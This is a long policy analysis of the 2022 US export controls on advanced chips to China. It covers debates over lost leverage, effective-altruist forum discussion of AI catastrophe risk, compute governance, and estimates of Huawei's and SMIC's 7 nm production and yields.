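Paul Scharre of CNAS made the case most directly, three months after the rules came out, in Foreign Policy's *Decoupling Wastes U.S. Leverage on China* (2023). He wrote that cutting off advanced chips gave up America's long-term leverage over Chinese AI and sped up China's drive to make its own. Scharre (2023), in *To Stay Ahead on AI, the U.S. Needs to Work with China*, explained more of the reasoning that April. He accepted that the controls would probably limit Chinese companies' ability to train the most advanced models, but thought that the United States would pay for this later. The argument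 needs five claims:

- China depends on chips made with American technology, and Washington can cut them off.
- This power gains value as AI needs more computing power.
- A ban on the whole country weakens it, because Chinese buyers and foreign suppliers then have reason to do without American technology.
- If sales had continued, Chinese companies would have gone on depending on them.
- Washington could sell to commercial buyers and still refuse the military and human rights abusers.

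Scharre's evidence for China's dependence was that the American restrictions of 2020 had crippled Huawei's worldwide 5G business. This shows how much damage a cut-off can do, but leverage is the power to win concessions, and Scharre mentions none that Huawei or Beijing made to end the restrictions.

A better example of American leverage came after the ban. China's commerce ministry had for years refused to let American officials check how Chinese companies used American technology. In November 2022, with a deadline for further blacklisting approaching, Beijing approved visits in Wuhan, Shanghai and several cities in Guangdong. Alan Estevez, the under secretary of commerce in charge of export controls, said the ministry had become more receptive since October. So Washington could still win concessions after imposing the controls, at least while it could threaten to blacklist more companies.

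The claim that a threat to withhold chips would grow more valuable had good support. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reports that the computing power used to train notable AI models had doubled roughly every six months since 2010, while the computing power that a dollar buys had doubled only every two to two and a half years. Developers made up the difference by spending more to buy more chips, so a country without access to chips would fall further behind the leaders each year. But the paper also reports that the computing power needed to reach any fixed level of ability keeps falling. The threat therefore gets stronger against a country that wants to match the best models, but weaker against one that wants a particular dangerous capability.

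Scharre argued that a ban would weaken the United States' power to restrict China's access to chips. China imported more than $400 billion of chips a year, which gave foreign companies a large incentive to design American technology out of their products. That figure covers all chips, and the October rules affected only a small part of the trade. Estevez confirmed at a CNAS event that October that the threshold would stay fixed, and Scharre expected the affected part to grow as a result.

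In the short run, Scharre worried more about allies than about Chinese engineers. In Levitz (2022), *Biden's New Cold War Against China Could Backfire*, a *New York Magazine* article, he warned, like Sheehan, that foreign toolmakers could replace their American parts. Chris Miller, the economic historian who wrote *Chip War*, told the magazine that China would not be able to make the machines itself "anytime soon". CNAS (2023), from Scharre's own think tank, described the policy as a bet that hurting China's capabilities now was worth more than keeping leverage for later. The bet assumed that China could not recover by building equivalents, which CNAS thought was certainly true in the short term.

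Whether China would have stayed dependent is much harder to say. Sheehan's account of the industry supports Scharre's view, but Sastry and colleagues cite Allen for the counterargument that China was working towards independence long before October 2022. After 2020, any large Chinese technology company could also see that the US might restrict it as it had Huawei. The dispute continued in 2026, after the Trump administration had relaxed the restrictions. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions*, called the idea that a well-supplied China would stay dependent on American technology a "reassuring story". Chinese buyers' response when Washington offered them chips again is better evidence than anything Scharre or his critics had in 2023.

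The remaining claim, that Washington could deny chips to the Chinese military while supplying everyone else, is the weakest. Khan and Flynn's 2020 plan also relied on it. The Chinese military had already bought Intel processors through shell companies, which was evidence against the claim.

### When does waiting pay?

Leverage that nobody uses may grow or disappear, and a small calculation with invented numbers shows what the choice depends on:

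value after *n* years = value today × gⁿ × dⁿ

Whether waiting makes the threat of a cut-off more valuable depends on how fast the harm it would do grows and how likely China is to remain dependent each year. Suppose the harm doubles every two years, so that it is four times as large after four years. If China has a 10 percent chance of escaping its dependence each year, the chance that it is still dependent after four years is 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent, and waiting makes the threat worth 2.6 times as much. If the yearly chance of escape is 40 percent, the chance that China is still dependent falls to about 13 percent, and the threat loses about half its value. Waiting breaks even when the yearly chance of escape is about 29 percent.

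Nobody in 2022 knew the real chance. The calculation also makes waiting look better than it is, because it leaves out whatever a ban achieves during those four years and assumes that a later government would be willing to act.

Washington can still bargain with China after imposing a ban by offering to lift it, provided that China still wants the chips. By 2026 some defenders of the controls were applying this argument to a possible agreement between the two countries to pause AI development. They said that a country that expects to lose a race has more reason to agree to stop it, and that lifting the controls before a deal would be like disarming before signing an arms treaty. Their opponents answered that a deal needs trust as well as leverage, and that the two governments did not trust each other. They added that neither the Biden nor the Trump administration had meant to use the controls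 to get a pause.

### The debate among people worried about catastrophe

People who fear that advanced AI could threaten humanity's survival had raised the question of timing earlier. On 14 October 2022, a week after the rules came out, Stephen Clare, writing as poppinfresh (2022), posted *The US expands restrictions on AI exports to China* on a forum for effective altruists. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and many of them work on global catastrophes. Clare asked how the controls would affect these risks to humanity's survival. He was surprised by how strong the rules were and how little anyone had said about their effects outside trade and technology.

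He first asked when, if ever, Chinese AI would catch up with American AI, and how that date compared with the arrival of very powerful systems. He thought the controls might in the long run produce a strong Chinese AI industry entirely separate from the American one, and he could not tell whether they would hold China back for years or decades.

Clare also considered whether the controls could lead to war. Countries that depend on each other for vital goods have more to lose by fighting, so separating the US and Chinese chip industries could make conflict more likely, though he found the evidence that trade promotes peace surprisingly mixed. There was also an argument that the controls might reduce the risk by postponing the moment when one great power overtakes another, if that moment is especially dangerous.

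Finally, he asked whether hostility over chips would make it harder for the two governments to cooperate on climate change, pandemics and the use of space.

The fullest reply came from a commenter with the username aogara, who estimated that the rules would slow Chinese AI by a few years but also reduce American influence over it. China would come to rely less on American chips, so the United States could no longer use them "to force safety standards" or other kinds of cooperation. The commenter thought the Chinese government more or less ignored the risk that AI could destroy humanity, so slowing Chinese AI was good but losing influence over it was bad. People who expected dangerous AI to arrive late would probably give more weight to influence.

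That last remark explains much of the disagreement. Suppose a ban sets China back by four years and then stops working. If dangerous systems arrive within those four years, the ban has covered the whole period that matters, and losing the leverage does no harm. If they arrive in twenty years, the delay will have ended long before, and the leverage will be gone. People who agreed about chips could therefore still disagree about the ban, because they expected dangerous AI at different times.

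Other commenters challenged the premise that the United States would handle AI more safely. One, ofer, asked what evidence showed that Beijing cared less than Washington about AI risks, and whether Washington was better placed to regulate AI companies. aogara answered that OpenAI and DeepMind took the risks seriously and gained from a policy that slowed Chinese rivals, and that Americans who worried about AI had some access to policymakers. aogara knew of no major Chinese group with the same concerns. ofer then pointed to the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which in 2019 had published principles that called for avoiding a "malicious AI race" and for research on the risks of superintelligence. Concordia Consulting, led by Brian Tse, was also promoting AI safety in China. If worse relations slowed the spread of such work, the controls would have done harm that could not be measured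 in chips.

There was also reason to doubt that Washington would have used its leverage for safety. Allen had written that the policy showed the administration believed the hype about AI's transformative potential. Charles He warned the forum's readers not to assume from this that officials shared their fears, since most officials and executives believed in some sense that AI was the future without worrying that it would escape human control. The official reasons for the rules support He's view, since they did not include this danger. The loss of leverage that aogara regretted was therefore real but speculative, because it mattered for safety only if a later, more worried government might have wanted to use that leverage.

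Geoffrey Miller feared the message China would take from the rules more than the lost leverage. He thought China would conclude that Washington considered AI central to future power and believed the two countries were already in an arms race, and that this would strongly encourage China to put even more money, talent and attention into AI. He admitted he was no China expert, but he had taught online classes at a Chinese university where, even before the controls, many students treated learning about AI as something of a patriotic duty.

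Some readers approved of the rules. Wei Dai, a cryptographer and longtime writer on AI risk, had no answers to Clare's questions but was impressed that someone in the government seemed to have worked out how to do the most damage to China's AI and chip industries with the least harm to everyone else. aogara had cited CodeGeeX, a large language model trained entirely on Chinese chips, as a sign that China was building alternatives. Wei Dai replied that those chips were Huawei's Ascend 910 processors, which TSMC had made in Taiwan and could no longer make.

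One commenter, Sharmake, thought it hardly mattered which country won the AI race, because a system that nobody can control is equally dangerous in either. Thomas Kwa answered that the controls might reduce the number of developers, make an American lead more likely and perhaps increase conflict, and that all of these affect whether anyone manages to build AI safely. Some of these effects would help and others would hurt, and Kwa did not estimate the net effect.

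### Forecasts of collapse and a warning about Taiwan

Other people in these circles expected the ban to do far more than slow China by a few years, and early news reports gave them reason to. Apple shelved a plan to buy memory chips from YMTC. A source had told Nikkei Asia that YMTC might eventually supply up to 40 percent of the memory for all iPhones. The chip designer Biren cut a third of its staff after TSMC stopped shipping its products. Bloomberg reported that China's industry ministry had called chip companies to emergency meetings, where many of them said the rules would doom the industry and officials seemed unsure what to do.

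Those who forecast collapse reasoned that failure would spread along the supply chain. A toolmaker that lost its customers would go bankrupt, the fabs that relied on it would then fail too, and the engineers would find other work. Years later, the industry would have to start again almost from nothing. Sheehan, by contrast, had expected the same links between companies to spread knowledge. The pessimists also warned against taking comfort from a quiet first month, because companies still had cash, spare parts and working machines.

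One of the few forecasters who gave numbers put China's chance of having a world-leading fab below 1 percent within ten years and below 5 percent within twenty, whatever Beijing did. The forecaster described these figures as off the cuff.

By late November, the pessimists were puzzled that Beijing had not announced a rescue, and some speculated that Xi Jinping did not think advanced chips were worth the money. Reuters then reported the support package of about $143 billion. The pessimists had been puzzled largely because they expected a government to respond within weeks.

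The same pessimists doubted that the ban would keep working. They thought an embargo works only once, because it hurts badly at first but the victim then learns to live without the goods. Their examples were Russia's attempt to blackmail Europe with gas and China's embargo on rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics. This is a stronger form of Scharre's worry, but later events weakened the rare earth example. According to Bresnick, new Chinese controls on rare earths frightened the Trump administration into a technological détente. Buyers had had years of warning and still depended on China, so a supplier can apparently use a chokepoint more than once if replacing the supply is slow and expensive enough.

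The gravest warning was that the controls made a war over Taiwan more likely. While Chinese companies could buy TSMC's best chips, a war that wrecked its fabs would hurt China too. Once the controls cut them off, Beijing had less to lose from such a war and might even gain, because its rivals would lose their chips. One writer expected that if China tried to invade Taiwan in the next ten years, historians would trace the attempt back to the week the rules came out. aogara also thought the controls made war more likely, and that losing Taiwan was probably better than raising the chance of nuclear war by 0.1 percent.

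The argument overstates what China had lost. The October rules still allowed TSMC to make most other chips for Chinese customers, so Beijing had a great deal to lose if TSMC's fabs were destroyed, though less than before.

### How long would the compute lever last?

Meanwhile, researchers were developing compute governance into a detailed programme. One of the best known was Lennart Heim, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI. In the 2023 80,000 Hours podcast *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, he called it an open question whether governments could practically stop people from gathering the chips for a large AI system. He was hopeful because orders of more than 1,000 chips for a couple of months would be hard to miss. In excerpts published under the same title, he also corrected a common belief about the export controls, explaining that they concerned chips for training AI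 in data centres, while the chips in tanks and rockets are closer to those in a washing machine. A safety regulator would want to track the same data-centre chips, so Washington's contest with China and the plans for governing AI depended on the same supply chain.

Not everyone in the field saw the controls as a threat to those plans. Haydn Belfield, a co-author of the 2024 report by Sastry and colleagues, described them as "the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime" for the best AI chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes this description and then lists what such a regime would still need, none of which the controls themselves provided. Officials would have to check who uses a chip after its sale, detect chips diverted through third countries, and keep banned users from renting equivalent computing power or combining weaker chips.

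Sastry and colleagues gave the most careful statement of the danger in February 2024. They argued that denying chips to China gives it a stronger incentive to build a supply chain free of American involvement. Building one would be "incredibly challenging", they wrote, but over time it could reduce the ability to govern AI through computing power. They mentioned Scharre's view that the controls came too early, and noted that Huawei's new phone chip had added to the concern. They called for research into more precise alternatives to broad denial. Neither they nor anyone else in these debates estimated how many years sooner the controls might make computing power ineffective as a means of governing AI.

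A separate Chinese supply chain would do much more damage to researchers' proposals for limits the United States could impose on China than to their proposals for agreements between the two countries. Limits built into chips, such as caps on how many can work together or a way to enforce rules remotely, work only if the chips' designers obey the government that wants the limits, so they would fail in China. An international register of AI chips, or an agreement that large training runs need several parties' consent, would have required Beijing's cooperation even without a separate supply chain. Data centres full of Chinese chips would still be large, use a lot of power and be possible to count. But agreement might become harder because, as some commentators had suggested in 2022, Beijing could easily see any proposal to limit computing power for safety after the ban as another attempt to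 cripple its industry.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) raises the same concern but says the controls had worked reasonably well up to then.

Control over chips was also going to become less effective even without Chinese competition. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two to two and a half years, a training run of fixed size costs between a sixteenth and a thirty-second as much after ten years, before counting any improvement in algorithms. Cheaper hardware brings each level of AI capability within reach of more people, including some whom no regulator is watching. Sastry and colleagues expected control over the most capable systems to last longer, because those systems should keep needing enormous numbers of chips for as long as extra computing power keeps improving AI. An independent Chinese chip industry in the 2030s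 could therefore be a serious loss for governing the most advanced AI, but the period in which chip controls could keep older and cheaper capabilities out of dangerous hands might be mostly over by then anyway. Sastry and colleagues advised using the large systems, while they could still be governed, to build defences against AI that would later run on hardware nobody could police.

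## What did Huawei's 2023 seven-nanometre phone chip prove?

Huawei began selling its Mate 60 Pro phone on 29 August 2023, while Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary whose department had issued the October 2022 controls, was visiting China. Huawei advertised the phone's satellite calls but gave no details of its processor, according to Reuters' *Teardown of Huawei's new phone shows China's chip breakthrough* (2023).

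Less than a week later, a Mate 60 Pro reached the Ottawa offices of TechInsights. Hutcheson recounts in *Huawei Strikes Back* that the firm's engineers stripped the epoxy from the processor, the Kirin 9000S, and recognised features typical of SMIC's manufacturing. They then measured the spacing of its transistors and lowest wires, which was tighter than in SMIC's 14 nm chips but looser than in 5 nm chips. TechInsights concluded that SMIC had made the chip with its second 7 nm process, called N+2.

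The phone should have surprised Washington less than it did. *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, Gregory Allen's October 2023 analysis for CSIS, reports that Chinese executives had discussed the coming chip in public that July. But a week after the launch, Jake Sullivan declined to comment on the chip until the government knew more about it.

### What Huawei had lost in 2019 and 2020

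In late 2018 only Apple and Huawei sold phones with 7 nm processors. Both companies designed their own chips, and TSMC made them. The US government put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, at first as punishment for breaking sanctions on Iran and lying about it. The listing left a large gap, because American companies could still sell Huawei many chips they made abroad, and TSMC could still make the chips Huawei designed.

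The Commerce Department closed this gap in two steps. In May 2020 it extended the foreign direct product rule to chips that Huawei designed, and in August to any chip that a company made with American technology and sold to Huawei. Huawei used the months in between to build a huge stockpile of chips. Its revenue still fell 28.5 percent between 2020 and 2021, and it sold Honor, which had made up most of its consumer phone business. Early in 2023 it hoped to sell 30 million phones that year, compared with the 240 million it sold in 2019.

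Huawei had needed a Chinese manufacturer for two years before the October 2022 controls, and SMIC had been working on its N+2 process since early 2020 or earlier. The resulting 7 nm chip used a less advanced process than Huawei had lost access to, since TSMC had made its 2020 predecessor, the Kirin 9000, at 5 nm.

### Making 7 nm chips without EUV

A fab can make 7 nm chips without EUV machines, though many politicians and journalists had assumed it couldn't. James points out in *China's SMIC Plays 7 nm Card* that both TSMC and Intel had made 7 nm chips with DUV. The ban on EUV sales made SMIC's work harder without blocking it.

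The DUV machines that fabs use for fine patterns shine light with a wavelength of 193 nm through a film of water. In one exposure they can print lines that repeat about every 80 nm. The finest wires in N+2 repeat about every 40 nm, so the fab has to get two lines out of each one that it prints. The usual method is self-aligned double patterning:

1. The lithography machine prints a row of temporary lines 80 nm apart.
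2. A deposition tool covers them with a thin, even film.
3. An etching tool removes the film from all the flat surfaces. Film remains only on the sides of the lines, so each line now has a thin wall on its left and another on its right.
4. A second etch removes the temporary lines and leaves the walls standing, 40 nm apart.
5. The fab uses the walls as a stencil and etches their pattern into the layer below.

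The fab can halve the spacing again by treating the walls as a new set of temporary lines and repeating the middle steps. In *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) worked out from a later Huawei chip that SMIC prints lines 128 nm apart and ends up with transistor fins 32 nm apart.

This method produces long unbroken lines. A circuit needs gaps in them, so the fab cuts the lines with further exposures, each of which must align almost exactly with the existing pattern. ASML is not allowed to sell China its most accurate machines. The limit is an alignment error of 1.5 nm, while the best machines achieve less than 1 nm, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*.

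The extra passes take up machine time. Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023), in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, estimated that SMIC's 7 nm process had more than 60 lithography layers, about 40 of them critical. They had heard that SMIC's first 7 nm fab would have 15 advanced DUV machines, and assumed that each could expose 165 wafers an hour. If all 60 layers need such a machine, the fab's output over a 30-day month is:

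15 machines × 165 exposures an hour × 720 hours ÷ 60 exposures per wafer ≈ 30,000 wafers

The calculation allows no time for repairs. If each wafer needed 20 more exposures, the same machines could process only about 22,000.

Patel and colleagues thought that running a future 5 nm process without EUV would raise the cost of lithography by 55 to 60 percent. Because lithography makes up only about 30 percent of the cost of processing a wafer, the whole wafer would cost about 20 percent more.

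Yield can fall much more, because every step is another chance to ruin a chip, and a fab that is slightly worse at each step can lose many more chips overall. Suppose, as a simplification, that each of 60 layers spoils 1 percent of the chips. Then 0.99⁶⁰, or 55 percent, survive. If each layer spoils only 0.2 percent, 89 percent survive.

### The cost of a working chip

The Kirin 9000S measures 107 square millimetres, and SMIC makes it on wafers 300 mm across. A common approximation for the number of whole chips on a wafer is:

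chips per wafer ≈ π × 150² ÷ 107 − π × 300 ÷ √(2 × 107) ≈ 660.6 − 64.4 ≈ 596

The first term divides the wafer's area by the chip's area, and the second subtracts the incomplete chips around the edge. The fab loses a few more chips to the gaps left for sawing them apart and to an unusable rim. Allen used 550 chips per wafer, which is consistent with this calculation. He also assumed a price of $10,000 a wafer, comparable to what Apple had paid TSMC for 7 nm.

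| Price of a wafer | Yield | Working chips | Cost per working chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 90% | 495 | $20 |
| $10,000 | 50% | 275 | $36 |
| $14,500 | 30% | 165 | $88 |

The last row is based on a later *Financial Times* report, which the market research firm TrendForce relayed. Industry sources said that SMIC charged 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC for 5 and 7 nm production and had less than a third of TSMC's yield. Together these differences make a working SMIC chip more than four times as expensive as one from TSMC.

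Huawei could probably absorb an extra $16 on an expensive phone, and perhaps even an extra $68. The Chinese state could also pay. Allen calculated that a 7 nm fab making 35,000 wafers a month could sell all its output for $4.2 billion a year, at $10,000 a wafer. That is about a tenth of the $40 billion chip fund that Reuters reported in September 2023 China was preparing. Low yields were therefore less of an obstacle than some American officials hoped, at least for phones.

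### How many could SMIC make?

Asia Times notes that SMIC has never disclosed its 7 nm yield, so outside figures are estimates. Before the phone went on sale, a Nomura analyst put the yield at about 50 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's Breakthrough 7nm Chips Projected at 50% Yield*. Allen's industry sources gave the same figure. TSMC reached 76 percent in early 7 nm production in 2017, and mature processes normally exceed 90 percent.

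Some commentators thought SMIC's yield was as low as 10 percent. Dylan Patel, whose consultancy SemiAnalysis had published the article with Ahmad and Xie, rejected this in ChinaTalk's *Huawei, SMIC, and Future of Export Controls*. He said the wires looked straight in TechInsights' images, whereas a poor process tends to leave them wavy. Phones with the Kirin 9000S also seemed to perform much alike in tests buyers posted online. A struggling fab often forces the chip designer to accept weaker chips, which makes the phones vary. Patel admitted that this evidence was soft.

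Patel and colleagues had also heard that SMIC had about 0.14 defects per square centimetre, roughly twice as many as TSMC. In the simplest model, yield falls exponentially with the area of the chip:

yield = e^(−area × defects per unit of area)

For a chip of 1.07 square centimetres, 0.14 defects per square centimetre gives a yield of 86 percent, while a yield of 50 percent implies about 0.65 defects per square centimetre. The difference matters far more for AI chips, which are much larger. The research group Epoch AI puts each of the two main pieces of silicon in Huawei's best AI chip of 2025 at about 6.65 square centimetres. At the lower defect rate, 39 percent of such pieces would work; at the higher rate, barely 1 percent would. The phone therefore did not show in 2023 whether China would soon be able to make large AI chips in quantity or hardly any at all.

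Later evidence is mixed but favours the lower defect rate. Morgan Stanley expected SMIC to have a 30 percent yield on AI chips by the end of 2025, according to Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*. For silicon of that size, that yield implies about 0.18 defects per square centimetre, which would give a yield of about 82 percent on the phone chip. The model does not account for chips that work but run too slowly, or for large chips that a company can still sell with faulty parts switched off. The *Financial Times* report, however, points to a much lower yield.

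Estimates of volume diverged just as widely. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies thought SMIC could make only a "very small" number of 7 nm chips and that some Mate 60 Pros might contain old TSMC chips from Huawei's stockpile. *Export Controls Are Only a Short-Term Solution to China's Chip Progress* (Hogan, 2023) reports their view and cites the phone's rapid sell-out as a sign that Huawei had few to sell, though strong demand would explain the sell-out equally well.

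Allen's sources described a larger operation, in which SMIC could process 35,000 advanced wafers a month and was using about a third of that capacity for 7 nm. With 550 chips on a wafer and a yield of 50 percent, that third would produce about 38 million phone chips a year. Huawei expected to sell about 20 million phones with the new chips in 2023. Industry analysts reported that it was aiming for 60 million in 2024, which would take about 18,000 wafers a month at the same yield.

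By April 2024 TechInsights expected Huawei to ship more than 50 million phones in China that year and lead the market, the South China Morning Post reported. Some of those would have been cheaper models with other chips. When Huawei launched its next flagship in late 2024, Tom's Hardware's *Huawei sticks to 7nm for latest processor as China's chip advancements stall* described SMIC as making 7 nm chips in high volume. SemiAnalysis later estimated SMIC's capacity for chips at 7 nm and below as 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026.

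Those who expected tiny volumes were therefore wrong, but the optimists overestimated how quickly SMIC would reach the next generation. Patel and colleagues forecast a true 5 nm chip in 2025 or 2026, but Huawei's flagship of late 2025 still used a refined version of the 7 nm process, according to TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025).

### How each side read the phone

Chinese state media celebrated. One editorial, which Allen quotes, declared that "extreme suppression by the US has failed".

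In Washington, people who called the rules a failure mostly wanted stricter ones. In a letter to the Commerce Department on 14 September, ten Republican committee leaders said SMIC had probably broken American law and blamed the department for writing weak rules and failing to enforce them (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2023). They demanded full sanctions on Huawei and SMIC, the withdrawal of every existing licence, and criminal charges against the companies' executives. Patel and colleagues also called the sanctions a failure and listed more than a dozen kinds of equipment, materials and services that the United States and its allies could restrict to stop China's chip industry.

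Raimondo's account of the phone changed. At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing on 19 September, she said that it had upset her and that the only good news was that the department had no evidence that China could make 7 nm chips "at scale". She was describing the evidence available three weeks after the launch, which left open how many chips SMIC could make. Lim (2023) reported in *Why U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo is calling Huawei’s new phone* that she told a Senate hearing in early October that the phone was "incredibly disturbing" and that she needed different tools to enforce the controls. Manners (2024), in *Huawei Mate 60 Pro processor made on SMIC 7nm N+2 process*, quotes her telling CBS News the following April that the phone showed the controls were working, because its chip was years behind American ones.

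Hogan had already made a fuller version of that last argument. SMIC could make 7 nm chips before the rules, so nobody should have expected the rules to take away that ability. The important question was whether they slowed SMIC down, and Hogan thought they had, because SMIC was still struggling with 7 nm yields when it could have been moving on to 5 nm.

TSMC was mass-producing 7 nm chips by 2018. SMIC was about five years behind if its first 7 nm chip was the one in Huawei's 2023 phone, or about three years behind if a simpler chip from 2021 counts. In 2020, Khan and Flynn had estimated that SMIC was about five years behind. Allen thought the gap had shrunk.

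Allen also thought the phone had exposed a failure. Washington had meant the October 2022 controls to push Chinese chipmaking backwards, but SMIC had moved forward. He blamed gaps in the American rules and the delay in bringing in Japan and the Netherlands, but warned against concluding that the controls were useless. A policy can miss its target without backfiring, and it can still leave the other side worse off than it would have been.

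### Did the October rules cause it?

The bitcoin-mining chip that TechInsights examined in July 2022 is the simplest evidence against crediting the October rules for SMIC's ability to make 7 nm chips. SMIC made it for a company called MinerVa with its first 7 nm process, N+1, and may have been selling such chips since July 2021. When readers asked whether this meant that American sanctions had failed, Abt pointed out in *SMIC's Next Generation Process* that SMIC had been working on 7 nm for many years. He expected its output to be very limited.

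Some experts doubted that the mining chip was really 7 nm. Jones (2022), in *Does SMIC have 7nm and if so, what does it mean*, reported that its fins were further apart than in TSMC's 10 nm process and that two other important spacings were the same. A mining chip is also much easier to make than a phone processor, because it repeats a simple calculation and needs little of the dense on-chip memory that a phone processor has. Critics of the rules can therefore fairly say that SMIC made its most impressive advance after October 2022. But SMIC had begun developing N+2 more than two years before then, and Allen thought that in 2021 it mainly lacked skill in using the machines it already had.

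SMIC got most of those machines legally. When the government blacklisted the company in December 2020, it told officials to presume denial of export licences only for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm and below. Very few machines fit that description. Industry sources told Allen that more than 90 percent of the equipment for one generation can sometimes be reused for the next. Between November 2020 and April 2021, the Commerce Department approved 188 licences for sales to SMIC, worth nearly $42 billion.

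After October 2022, SMIC could keep buying chipmaking equipment from the Netherlands and Japan, whose own restrictions began to take effect only in July 2023. China imported $5 billion of this equipment in June and July 2023, mostly from those two countries, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. South Korean firms supplied spare parts and maintenance.

SMIC may also have obtained some American goods illegally. Patel and colleagues said it bought machines supposedly for 28 nm production and used them for 7 nm. Allen's sources disagreed about this. One called the illegal diversion of parts and materials "rampant", while others said the rumours about complete machines were false.

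If SMIC relied on foreign machines, the phone is poor evidence that China had learned to do without them. Allen's sources said that China's toolmakers together could supply less than 10 percent of the types of advanced equipment a 7 nm fab needs. Industry officials thought Huawei had probably designed the chip with pirated American software, and the phone's memory came from SK Hynix in South Korea, which said it had stopped selling to Huawei. The phone therefore did not disprove Schneider's forecast that China would need perhaps a decade or more to make 7 nm chips at scale without American technology, though it made that forecast much less reassuring.

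### Huawei as customer and organiser

The better argument for a backfire is that Huawei helped the rest of the industry. Before 2020 it had been one of TSMC's largest customers, and its chips and Apple's were among the first that TSMC made at 5 nm. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to help SMIC raise its output and yield, as Apple does for TSMC, and thought this would let SMIC make large AI chips within about two years. Sheehan had said a ban would force Chinese companies into this kind of partnership.

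Huawei's influence also spread well beyond SMIC. In March 2023 the Chinese government reportedly centred a new drive for self-reliance on Huawei, SMIC and the toolmakers AMEC and Naura, and Huawei in effect led it. Huawei and its partners worked on design software, chipmaking equipment, fabs, AI chips and the software to run them. Revenue at China's ten largest makers of chipmaking equipment rose by 39 percent to $2.2 billion in the first half of 2023. One of Allen's industry sources said these companies were advancing faster than expected.

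This supports the claim that American restrictions led to more Chinese effort. The restrictions of 2019 and 2020 were mostly responsible, since they drove Huawei from TSMC to SMIC. Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market had also risen from 8.5 percent in 2020 to 25 percent in the first ten months of 2022, almost entirely before the October rules, although they sold mainly to fabs making older chips. The March 2023 initiative is easier to link to the October rules because it came five months after them, but China had treated chip self-sufficiency as a national security priority since 2018.

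The phone is much weaker evidence that China got further than it would have without the October rules. SMIC, China's leading foundry, was already developing the process and had most of the machines, as well as a customer with no other supplier. Without the rules it would also have kept its American engineers and suppliers, and might have made the same chip sooner or more cheaply. The 2020 restrictions on Huawei, however, probably strengthened SMIC. Without them, Huawei would probably have kept buying better chips for its phones from TSMC, and SMIC would have had to develop its 7 nm process without its most valuable customer.

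As for a net loss to the United States, the phone threatened some American sales, chiefly Apple's. Patel and colleagues estimated that Apple had sold 35 to 45 million more iPhones because of the earlier ban on Huawei, and that a full Huawei recovery could cost it more than $20 billion a year. They thought Qualcomm and its Taiwanese rival MediaTek could lose up to $7.6 billion. But these companies had won most of that business only because of the ban, so losing it would return them roughly to where they had been in 2019.

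## How many advanced chips can China make for itself now?

In 2026 China could make perhaps 750,000 to a million AI chips with its own processors and memory, each about half as fast as the chip Nvidia introduced in 2022. It could also make tens of millions of phone processors. These figures are based on outsiders' estimates, because Huawei and SMIC keep their output of advanced chips secret. Many published totals are higher because they include Huawei chips with parts from Taiwan and South Korea.

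### SMIC's best process

Since the 2023 phone, SMIC has brought one new process into volume production, N+3, which is used for Huawei's flagship phone chip of late 2025, the Kirin 9030. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* confirms that SMIC made the chip on N+3 and places that process well short of the 5 nm processes at TSMC and Samsung. Measurements of the chip therefore don't support the claim in some trade publications that N+3 is a 5 nm process, or the rumours, relayed in the *American Affairs* article *Innovation under Pressure* (2026), that any true 5 nm chips were coming from TSMC through middlemen.

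In June 2026 STEEL Team and colleagues compared the chip with a cheap phone processor that TSMC had made on N6, an improved 7 nm process. SMIC's N+3 process fits 113.4 million transistors into a square millimetre, slightly more than the 107.7 million on N6. But N+3 costs more and leaves less room for error, because SMIC has to use quadruple patterning for the lowest layer of wires, where TSMC needs only double patterning. The chip performs about as well as the processors in three-year-old Android flagships. Apple's low-power core is 20 percent faster than Huawei's best core and draws 1 watt instead of 4.5, though some of that difference comes from Huawei's designs.

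SMIC was still at least five years behind TSMC at the end of 2025, since TSMC was already making 5 nm chips for Huawei in 2020. Khan and Flynn found a similar gap in 2020, so SMIC has advanced since then, but no faster than TSMC.

Epoch AI reports that Nvidia's newest chips come from a TSMC process with about 224 million transistors per square millimetre, roughly twice the density of SMIC's N+3. STEEL Team and colleagues think SMIC's next process could reach about 138 million, similar to TSMC's 5 nm, if it tightens several layers at once. Tightening any one of those layers is plausible, but tightening them all together would be harder than the move to N+3.

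### How many advanced wafers?

Some 85 to 90 percent of SMIC's capacity makes older chips. The company reported total capacity of about 1.12 million eight-inch-equivalent wafers a month at the end of September 2026, according to *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*. That equals about 500,000 of the twelve-inch wafers that advanced fabs use, which have 2.25 times the area. SemiAnalysis estimated SMIC's capacity for chips at 7 nm and below at 45,000 of these larger wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026. *Innovation under Pressure* puts it at about 70,000, split evenly between two Shanghai fabs.

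The same article suggests that China as a whole could approach 100,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2026 if new fabs at Huawei and at Hua Hong, another Chinese foundry, start up in time. STEEL Team and colleagues report that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong on the government's orders.

Huawei's fabs are harder to judge. *Innovation under Pressure* describes two in Shenzhen and one in Dongguan, equipped partly with ASML machines that Huawei obtained in 2023 and 2024, probably through intermediaries. One of the companies involved, Pengxinwei, is trying to get a 14 nm line working before moving to a process similar to TSMC's 7 nm. The paper expected these fabs to struggle to reach commercial yields even at 14 nm in 2026, so its own figure of 100,000 wafers looks optimistic. If the Shenzhen fabs do succeed, Huawei could move most of its advanced production there and free SMIC's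 lines for other customers.

### Huawei's AI chips

Huawei sells its AI chips under the name Ascend. Estimates of how many it makes have varied widely:

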